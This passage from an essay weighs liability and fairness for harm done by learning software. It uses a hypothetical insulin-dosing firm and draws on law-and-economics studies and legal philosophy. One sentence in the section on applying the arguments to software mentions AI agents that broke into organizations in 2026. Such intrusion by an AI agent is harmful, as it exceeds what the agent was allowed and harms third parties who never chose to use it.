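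Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Causation and Forseeability*, proposes much the same line under the name "expensive foreseeability", which excludes from liability only risks that are too costly to anticipate. He makes an exception for a firm that cannot name a particular danger but knows that its activity tends to produce surprises, like somebody who hands a child a loaded gun. Making such a firm pay for unforeseen harm discourages the activity itself. Calder had no reason to think about anybody's sense of smell, but it knew that a program free to invent dosing schedules would produce more surprises than one following fixed rules. If it had been liable for them, it might have let the program learn only from simulations, or limited new schedules to a few hospitals at first.

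Firms may also do too much research and take too much care if courts judge them by what people know at the time of the trial, and too little of both if courts use what people knew when the firm acted. Faure and colleagues think nobody can say in the abstract which error is worse. They also note that a firm may investigate unknown risks even without liability for them, because research sometimes brings good news, such as that an expensive precaution is unnecessary. Ben-Shahar, whom they cite, suggests that such a firm might keep bad news secret.

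Faure and colleagues think courts should expect more knowledge from firms that can acquire it cheaply, and software firms often can. Calder already has records of every dose, and it could try new features in a few hospitals and compare the results before releasing the features to the rest. Those records wouldn't have revealed the loss of smell, because no hospital was measuring it. But a short questionnaire after discharge would cost far less than a drug trial, so fewer dangers should count as too expensive to discover.

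### Firms that cannot pay and harms nobody traces

These models assume that the firm pays for the harm it causes. A firm that could not pay the damages a court would award is judgment-proof, and it ignores the part of the harm it could not pay for.

In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer worth $5 billion chooses the cheapest safety programme under strict liability but might buy a better one, though not the best, under negligence. A single bad update could create the same problem for a dosing company with $20 million in assets.

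Wider liability can create judgment-proof firms, which have too few assets to pay damages. Fondazione Rosselli's *Analysis of the Economic Impact of the Development Risk Clause*, a 2004 study for the European Commission, warned that a firm could move its riskier operations into a separate limited company and let that company go bankrupt after a large lawsuit. The researchers had heard that companies exporting to the United States sometimes did this. It would be easy in software, since a dosing company can rent its servers and own little apart from its code.

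Shavell has long regarded insolvency as a reason for regulation. Weil tries to solve the same problem through the courts, by proposing that developers pay for disasters they risked but that did not happen.

Liability is also a weaker incentive to prevent harm when injured people don't know what injured them. Suppose only one in four patients who lose their sense of smell connects the loss with Calder's software. Calder then expects to pay for $7.5 million of the $30 million harm, so the trial is worth only $700,000 to the company, and Calder doesn't run it.

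Sometimes it is clear that software is causing injuries but not which ones. Suppose a complication affects six in 1,000 patients on ordinary dosing and ten in 1,000 on Calder's. The software then caused four of every ten cases among its patients. Each patient has to show that it probably caused her own, and since the chance is only 40%, they all lose. Ben-Shahar calls this a problem of "recurring misses". One solution is to make the firm pay 40% of the loss in every case, so that its total bill equals the harm it did. California's highest court did something similar in 1980, when it made manufacturers of DES, a drug that had injured the daughters of women who took it while pregnant, pay according to their shares of the market. This kind of liability leads to more lawsuits and requires courts to estimate probabilities precisely, though a firm that logs millions of doses has unusually good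 data for the estimate.

### Benefits the firm does not capture and users who could take care

Strict liability can also deter firms too much. Ramakrishnan argues, about general-purpose models, that a firm that pays for all the harm it causes but earns only part of the benefit will do less than it should. Faure and colleagues cite a swine flu vaccine that manufacturers agreed to market only after the US government promised to be the sole defendant in any lawsuit. They think courts should be cautious about imposing liability for unknown risks when a product serves an important social purpose, and that the public might bear the cost instead. Paying for injuries out of public funds, however, gives the manufacturer no reason to look for the danger.

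Shavell proved that when victims can also help prevent accidents, no liability rule based only on care and harm leads both sides to choose the right amount of activity. In his example, drivers will drive the right amount only if they bear the whole cost of accidents. The same is true of pedestrians and walking, but the two groups can't both bear the whole cost. Courts therefore have to choose whose activity it is more important to limit.

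The choice is easy for Calder because an unconscious patient can do nothing to make her insulin dose safer. It is harder for a business that gives an AI agent the company credit card. If the developer had to cover every bad purchase, a customer who took reasonable care would have no reason to use the agent less often. Similarly, the owner of a power mower in Shavell's article has no reason to mow less if the manufacturer pays for his injuries. Shavell noted that a negligence rule combined with a tax on the amount of activity could give both sides the right incentives. Software companies already meter use, so such a tax would be simple to collect, but someone would have to estimate the likely harm from each use.

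### What the studies found

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, used data from the early 1980s to examine how liability costs affected research spending and new products at American manufacturing firms. Higher expected liability costs were associated with more innovation when those costs were low or moderate, and with less when they were very high. At the average level in the sample, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15%, so a firm that spent 4% of its sales on research would have spent about 3.5% without liability. The link was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing methods, which makes sense if firms were responding to lawsuits over design.

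It is hard to tell cause from effect in this kind of comparison, because new products also attract lawsuits. Fondazione Rosselli cites Viscusi's figures, in which firms with significant product patents paid about 5% more for liability insurance, relative to sales, than other firms. The rise and fall is still a more useful result than a single average, because it means both sides of the debate could be right about different firms.

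In an early study, Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo looked at American states that had limited the malpractice liability of doctors and hospitals. Patenting of medical devices tended to fall after these reforms, particularly in fields where doctors faced the most claims. The likely reason is that doctors who fear lawsuits will pay more for equipment that prevents mistakes. By the same reasoning, a hospital that has to pay for its own dosing errors has more reason to buy safe dosing software.

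Liability can also reduce innovation, as it did for medical implants. Around 1990, a small company that made jaw implants went bankrupt, and injured patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon. Large chemical companies earned very little from implants, and several stopped supplying materials for them. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) measured the effect with a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. The suppliers' increased liability risk led to a large fall in implant innovation. It had no significant effect on the suppliers' own polymer patents, so the harm fell on the small market that depended on their materials.

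Lawsuits against device makers have a narrower effect. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) matched product liability suits with new product launches at leading device firms. After a suit, both the defendant and other firms making the same category of device became less likely to launch new products. The decline did not spread to other categories, and the firms did not patent less. Fewer launches are bad for patients if the missing products were good, but some may have been unsafe, and launch counts don't distinguish between the two.

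None of these studies measured accidents. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) reviewed the evidence on whether product liability prevents them. Researchers had not found that it made products significantly safer, perhaps because dangerous products already lose customers and often face regulation. Victims often had their own insurance, and getting a dollar to them through the liability system took, on average, more than a dollar in legal expenses. This expense adds to Geistfeld's objection that wider liability makes people pay twice for insurance. Polinsky and Shavell concluded that product liability was often not worth its cost for widely sold products, though it might be worthwhile where markets and regulation were weak.

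Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) defended product liability in a reply. The evidence on safety is also weaker than Polinsky and Shavell's conclusion might suggest. Legal expenses are easy to count, but a real improvement in safety could easily go unnoticed when a whole country adopts a rule at about the same time, because researchers have few unaffected firms to compare with.

### The survey behind the European defence

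Fondazione Rosselli studied the development risk defence most directly, but its evidence is thin. It sent questionnaires to 291 companies, consumer groups, insurers, governments and experts, and interviewed many of them by telephone. It received 89 replies, only 24 of them from companies or producers' associations.

Researchers asked producers what they would do if Europe abolished the defence. About 36% said they would spend more on safety research, 32% would try to buy insurance, 24% would stop or greatly reduce innovation, and 8% expected no significant change. So few producers replied that 24% is about six of them. The producers were also predicting their own behaviour, and their industry had lobbied to keep the defence. Buying insurance may have been unrealistic, since the researchers expected insurers to refuse to cover these risks.

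Finland and Luxembourg were the only countries that had no such defence for any product. In 2002 Finland ranked well above the European average on most measures of innovation. Insurers asked firms about their exports to North America but not to Finland or Luxembourg, and 94% of producers took no special precautions when selling in those two countries. The researchers found no evidence that lacking the defence had significantly hindered innovation anywhere.

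They nevertheless recommended keeping the defence, arguing from theory and from their interviews that without it firms would concentrate on small improvements and attempt fewer radical inventions. Finland's experience can't settle the matter, because a firm's liability depends on where it sells its products. Finland's exports were worth about 29% of its GDP, and a third of them went to the rest of the Union, where nearly every country had the defence. But the fear that abolishing the defence would stifle innovation rested mainly on producers' predictions, and the one available comparison did not support it.

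### How far this applies to software

Software companies have paid little for injuries so far, because American courts have doubted that software is a product and contracts have capped what business customers can recover. Judging by Viscusi and Moore's findings, a moderate increase in liability from this low level would be more likely to encourage research than discourage it. The danger for software is a sudden jump in liability. One bad update can reach every customer, so a firm that has never paid a claim could face hundreds at once.

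The implant study is a better guide to the companies that supply general-purpose AI models. A supplier might earn very little from Calder yet face claims for every overdose, and under the European directive a patient can recover her whole loss from the maker of a defective component. Like the chemical companies, the supplier could refuse to serve medical customers and keep the rest of its business. Congress eventually passed a law protecting the suppliers of implant materials. A similar exemption for AI would be harder to justify, because a model affects the finished product's behavior much more than a raw polymer does.

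Polinsky and Shavell's scepticism applies to some kinds of software better than others. Calder's customers are professionals, and the FDA reviews dosing software before it goes on sale, though Glucommander did not go through the most demanding review. Ordinary people choose chatbots, usually with no way to compare their risks, and no American regulator approves a chatbot before release. The organizations that AI agents broke into in 2026 were not customers, so they could not have avoided the danger by choosing another supplier.

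The medical device studies measured innovation by patents and product launches, which suit software badly because software firms release improvements continuously and patent few of them. A device maker that stops launching new models leaves the old ones in patients' bodies, whereas Calder can repair every copy of its software overnight. If liability made Calder test its updates for longer, a study that counted launches might record less innovation even if patients were safer.

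The think tank ECIPE (2023) included software in its estimates and found that legal uncertainty significantly reduces output in Europe's technology industries. But it measured how much legal risk businesses perceive in general, so its results are weak evidence about any particular liability rule. A clear strict liability rule could even reduce uncertainty, for instance by settling whether software is a product.

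The European directive gives economists a chance to do better. The more promising study would compare programs that can injure people, which come under the new rules, with programs whose failures cost only businesses money, which do not. If a difference in testing or new features opened up between them after 9 December 2026, when the rules start to apply to software, it would be some evidence of the directive's effect. Some countries will be late in applying the rules, but comparing them with countries that are on time would run into the problem Fondazione Rosselli had with Finland, because most software firms sell across the whole Union.

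## Whether it is fair to charge a firm for harm it could not foresee

A rule can give firms good incentives and still be unfair to whoever pays. Incentives do little to decide who should pay for the smell accident. If no sensible trial would have revealed the danger, making Calder pay mostly moves the loss from the patients to the firm. Neither side was careless, so the question is which of them should bear the loss.

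*The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability* (Keating, 1997) cites a study of product liability opinions in which judges appealed to fairness more often than to efficiency, especially when the two conflicted. But judges who relied on fairness also found it harder to explain why it favoured one side, and philosophers of law have tried to supply the explanation.

### Taking the rough with the smooth

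The simplest argument for charging the firm is that whoever takes the profit from an activity should also bear the losses. Property law already works this way. When a buyer becomes entitled to the income from goods, the risk that they spoil normally passes to him too. Honoré (1998) argues more generally, in *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance*, that someone who controls a situation that may turn out well or badly can keep the gains but must bear the risk of loss.

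The principle rests on the idea of outcome responsibility, which Honoré developed in a 1988 article. People have to act without knowing everything that matters, so every action is a bet on its outcome. A man who unavoidably trips a stranger is not to blame, but he did trip her, and he ought to apologize and help her up. Honoré thinks people could not have a sense of who they are without accepting such results as their own doing, and he also applies the idea to businesses and states.

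Under Honoré's idea of outcome responsibility, Calder cannot treat its patients' loss of smell like a flu outbreak that happened to reach them. But outcome responsibility does not establish how much Calder owes. Honoré accepts that a responsible party may only have to acknowledge the harm and apologize. Requiring full compensation also takes an argument about how to share the cost.

### Sharing the cost among those who benefit

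Keating (2006), in *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck*, defends enterprise liability. He starts from the idea that people who live together as equals should be able to accept the terms on which they endanger one another. Drivers endanger each other about equally, so a careful driver who hits another careful driver has not taken advantage of anyone. Other risks run mostly one way. Cricketers, for example, can hit passers-by with a ball but face no comparable danger from them. In those cases, Keating thinks people should presumptively bear the burdens in proportion to their benefits.

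The size of the firm also matters. If two individuals collide, strict liability only moves a crushing loss from one unlucky person to another. But a company that fills enough bottles of Coke can predict roughly how many will burst and what the injuries will cost, and can include that cost in the price. Suppose Calder treats a million patients a year and 100 of them suffer losses of $300,000 each. The total is $30 million, or $30 a patient. The 100 have a much stronger objection to bearing their losses alone than the others have to paying $30 each.

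Keating's argument depends on the firm being able to predict its accidents, so it fits the insulin accident well. Calder can predict the comas and include the cost of compensation in its price. Keating would treat compensation as a condition of running the software, so Calder would do wrong only if it injured people and refused to pay them.

The smell accident doesn't fit nearly as well, because Calder could not have priced or insured a danger that nobody had imagined. A defender of enterprise liability might answer that although nobody can say which medical program will have an undiscovered side effect, some probably will over many programs and years. Keating notes that the law sometimes spreads costs across a whole industry, as it has for black lung disease among miners. A small levy on all medical software would suit his principle better than one enormous bill to Calder, though whoever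 set the levy would have very little data.

### A fair chance to avoid paying

The main objection to charging the firm is that people should be able to avoid liability by choosing how to act. *Moral and Legal Responsibility* (1990), a dissertation on product liability, builds on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's criticism of criminal liability without fault to argue that when people cannot predict whether they will be liable, the law fails to respect them as beings who make choices.

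Steel (2025), in *Liability and Fault in Reasonableness and Risk*, separates this complaint from two that overlap with it: that the firm broke no duty, and that it has to pay purely because of bad luck. Steel thinks the complaints lose force when the firm freely chose an activity that it knew would injure somebody. The insulin accident fits that description. In the smell accident, Calder could be sure of avoiding liability only by not letting the software invent dosing schedules. It had that option and knew it was giving up some control, so the accident was not purely bad luck. But if that is enough to make a firm pay for any harm, then everybody has a fair chance to avoid liability, because anyone can stay at home.

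Steel gives the example of a farmer who takes every reasonable precaution with a chemical that turns out to be toxic and reaches land several miles away. He argues that liability for such accidents is unlikely to paralyse people if it covers only known or reasonably foreseeable risks that they take for their own benefit. Liability limited in this way would not cover the loss of smell.

The patients had even less chance to avoid the harm than Calder did, and Steel has a good argument for why that matters. Suppose a woman reasonably but wrongly believes that a man is attacking her, and is about to injure him in self-defence. Most people think he may protect himself. He may even throw her chest containing £10,000 at her if that is the only way to do so. If she does injure him, it is then hard to see why he may not take the £10,000 if he needs it to repair the injury. Her mistake was innocent,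 but he does not have to pay for the injury it caused.

A firm has a strong complaint if the rule comes after the accident. A firm that knows the rule in advance can raise its prices, save money or stay out of the business. Zellentin (2018), in *Outcome Responsibility*, considers people who blamelessly contributed to climate change through past emissions. She points out that the usual justification for making blameless people pay appeals to an established practice, such as strict liability, and so fits poorly with conduct that came before the practice. The AI LEAD Act has the same problem, since the bill would apply to new lawsuits over old injuries.

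### Causing harm and doing wrong

The legal philosopher Ernest Weinrib rejects the idea of sharing costs through lawsuits. In his view, a lawsuit exists to correct a wrong between the particular person who did harm and the particular person who suffered it. Calder's ability to pass costs on to its customers is not part of what happened between Calder and the patient, so it gives the patient no claim. Huberman, who follows Weinrib here, adds that a tort requires both wrongdoing and harm, so Calder is not liable if it took proper care.

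Causing a loss does not always make a firm liable. Steel gives the example of a coffee shop that takes customers from a worse one nearby and owes it nothing, even though it gains from its rival's loss. Physical injury is different because people have a right to be safe from it, but Weinrib and Keating disagree about whether that right protects people only from injuries caused by carelessness.

Weinrib's view explains why a patient sues Calder and not whichever company is richest. It also exposes a weakness in arguments about spreading losses. Arthur Ripstein, another legal philosopher, asks why a scheme meant to soften bad luck should help only people who suffer one kind of it. A patient who loses her sense of smell to a virus needs the money just as much as one who sues Calder, but nobody proposes that a software company pay her.

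Keating answers that the rules about how people may endanger each other can be unjust, even though a virus cannot treat anybody unjustly. He relies on *Vincent v. Lake Erie*, a 1910 Minnesota case in which a ship stayed tied to a dock during a storm, which saved the ship but damaged the dock. The shipowner had the right to leave it there but still had to pay for the damage. Keating thinks it would have been wrong to save the ship at the dock owner's expense and then refuse to repair the dock.

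The shipowner knew the dock would be damaged. The insulin accident is fairly close to that case, because Calder knows that the comas will happen. The smell accident is different, because Calder did not knowingly sacrifice anybody. Steel doubts that a principle about benefits can easily be limited to knowing harm, since almost everything people do for their own benefit puts others at some risk. But if the principle extends to every risk, it covers ordinary driving as well as dosing software, which is more than Keating wants.

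### Does profit matter?

The profit argument must cover companies that seek a profit but lose money, as many young software companies do for years. Steel points out that the owner in the dock case should have to pay even if the ship had sunk anyway, because the owner damaged the dock in the hope of a benefit. Honoré's principle has the same result, because it applies to anyone who stands to gain. But holding unprofitable firms liable weakens one argument for liability, which is that a firm that made more from an activity than the harm cost can pay compensation and be no worse off than if it had never begun. A firm that made nothing has no gains to hand back, so compensation would leave it worse off.

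The principle also applies to organizations that are not businesses. Keating applies it to the Coast Guard, which had to pay for the damage when one of its sailors, who was drunk, flooded a dock. The Coast Guard earned nothing from shore leave, but it let sailors go ashore partly for its own purposes.

A charity that gives dosing software to clinics that cannot afford Calder's would be a harder case. Steel thinks that someone who injures one person purely to help another has a reason to compensate the injured person, but usually no duty to. He suggests that the people whose interests justified taking the risk owe the compensation. Here those people are the patients, who cannot practically pool their money after an accident. But the charity chose the project, and it can buy insurance and ask its donors to pay the premium. An injured patient might also reasonably ask why the motives of the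 people running the pump should decide whether she can pay for her care.

The case for charging a volunteer who writes free software is much weaker. The volunteer may not know who uses the program and has no price to raise. The European directive excludes non-commercial software, and this is a good reason for doing so. The same reasoning does not excuse a company that gives away an app to attract customers or collect data.

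Benefiting from a harm is also not enough to create a duty to compensate for it. In another of Steel's examples, an out-of-control car hits the car in front of yours, which shields you from injury. You gained from the other driver's loss, but you did nothing to cause it. The hospital and most of the patients gained from Calder's pulsing in much the same way. The best argument for charging Calder is that it ran the program and did so for its own ends.

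### Who finally pays

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes observed in 1897 that the cost of industrial accidents "sooner or later goes into the price paid by the public". The same applies to the insulin accident. If ten comas cost $1 million each and the product has a million patients, the price has to rise by about $10 per patient to cover them. Competitors with similar error rates would have to raise their prices too. Hospitals would pass the cost on to health insurers, and so to people who pay premiums or taxes.

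Keating thinks this is fair, because the buyers of a product benefit from the risk along with the sellers. The patient in the coma pays the same $10 as everybody else, which seems fair, since she might have been one of the many patients the software helped. The other customers owe her nothing beyond that because they didn't run the software, and nobody suggests that she should be able to claim compensation from them.

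When a firm did not foresee a harm, different people pay for it. Calder cannot now charge the patients who benefited from steadier blood pressure, and it can't easily charge new customers more, because they can switch to a competitor that never had the problem. Shareholders therefore lose first. They would have gained if the pulsing had succeeded, so they have little reason to complain, and they can lose only what they invested. Employees may lose their jobs, although most of them would have gained little from the success. If the company fails, the harmed patients bear the remaining loss. The argument that everyone who benefits should share the cost therefore works mostly for harm that a firm could have included in its prices.

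### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think nobody can justly be held responsible for what learning software does. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose. On this view, programmers have that control over a traditional program, so they are responsible for any mistake in it, but nobody has enough control over a system that keeps learning in use.

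Matthias imagines a robotic dog that discovers it can save battery power by galloping, and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer never programmed it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on. He thinks it would be unjust to blame either, but that people will not give up such machines, so society faces a "responsibility gap".

Matthias's own account of the technology suggests one reply. A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so a manufacturer that releases one knows that errors will follow, even if it does not know which. Matthias concedes in a note that the maker of a learning lift might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. The gap is therefore narrower than the example of the dog suggests, because a toy company can foresee that a robot that changes how it moves may knock over a child. The loss of smell is a better example of a real gap,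 because general knowledge about learning systems gave no reason to expect it.

Another reply is that "responsibility" covers several things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps, which concern blame, people's ability to explain what happened, accountability to the public, and engineers' duty to prevent harm. Compensation would not close all of them. After Calder paid, hospitals would still need to know why the software had started pulsing and whether it might do something similar again.

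The gap in compensation is the easiest to close. Huberman worries that courts might treat harm from a machine's learned behaviour like harm from a natural event, and would close the gap by making firms liable for their software as employers are for their employees. Matthias mentions that societies use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. But he discusses moral and legal responsibility together, and so moves quickly from the point that a manufacturer does not deserve blame to the conclusion that it should not be liable.

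### Paying without being to blame

Much of the disagreement is about that step. The philosopher Thomas Nagel thought strict liability irrational as a moral position, and he would be right if it meant condemning careful people. But Steel observes that blame is an act or an attitude, while liability is only a legal position. A court can order Calder to pay without blaming it. Adams (2014) similarly argues that someone can be responsible for an outcome, in one sense, without deserving punishment.

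When an individual compensates someone he has harmed, conscience and a sense of fairness are hard to separate as motives. *Moral Luck, Responsibility, and Systems of Tort Liability* (Voyiakis, 2020) discusses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something that a passenger beside him would not, and may want to compensate the family as a way of facing what he did. Or he may think it unfair that they should bear the cost. Williams suggests asking whether the driver would feel just as settled if an insurance company had paid. If so, the payment has little to do with his conscience.

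Calder would always pass that test. It has no conscience, and the engineers who feel guilty about the accident do not pay the damages. Liability also does less harm to a company than to a person. In a story that Keating borrows from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, a driver glances at a shoe sale, hits a motorcyclist and goes bankrupt over a $5 million claim. If it seems harsh to ruin him for a moment's carelessness, it is worse to ruin someone who was careful. Shareholders, by contrast, can spread their investments over many companies, so no single accident need cost them their homes.

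The objections about blame and personal ruin mostly do not apply when the defendant is a large company. They still apply to a programmer who sells a dosing app to a dozen clinics from her spare room, even though she makes a profit. They also apply to punitive damages, which, unlike compensation, condemn the firm. If a court made Calder pay for the loss of smell, it should award the patients compensation but no punitive damages.

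Even if payment is separated from blame, Weinrib could still ask why Calder should pay rather than the public. New Zealand has a public scheme that compensates people for accidental injuries and protects those who caused them from personal liability. According to Voyiakis, the philosopher David Enoch thinks such schemes may deprive people of a way to take responsibility for what they have done. That may matter to the lorry driver, but hardly to Calder. Keating, in *The Theory of Enterprise Liability and Common Law Strict Liability*, objects to spreading the costs of an activity over people unconnected with it.

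His objection is convincing for the comas, which Calder could predict and charge for, but less so for the loss of smell, because Calder cannot now collect from the patients who benefited. In a country with a good public scheme, fairness gives only a modest reason to make Calder's shareholders pay. Where there is no such scheme, the loss must fall on either the shareholders or the 100 people who lost their sense of smell. The shareholders invested hoping to gain from whatever the software learned to do, and they can bear the loss more easily, which seems reason enough to make them pay.
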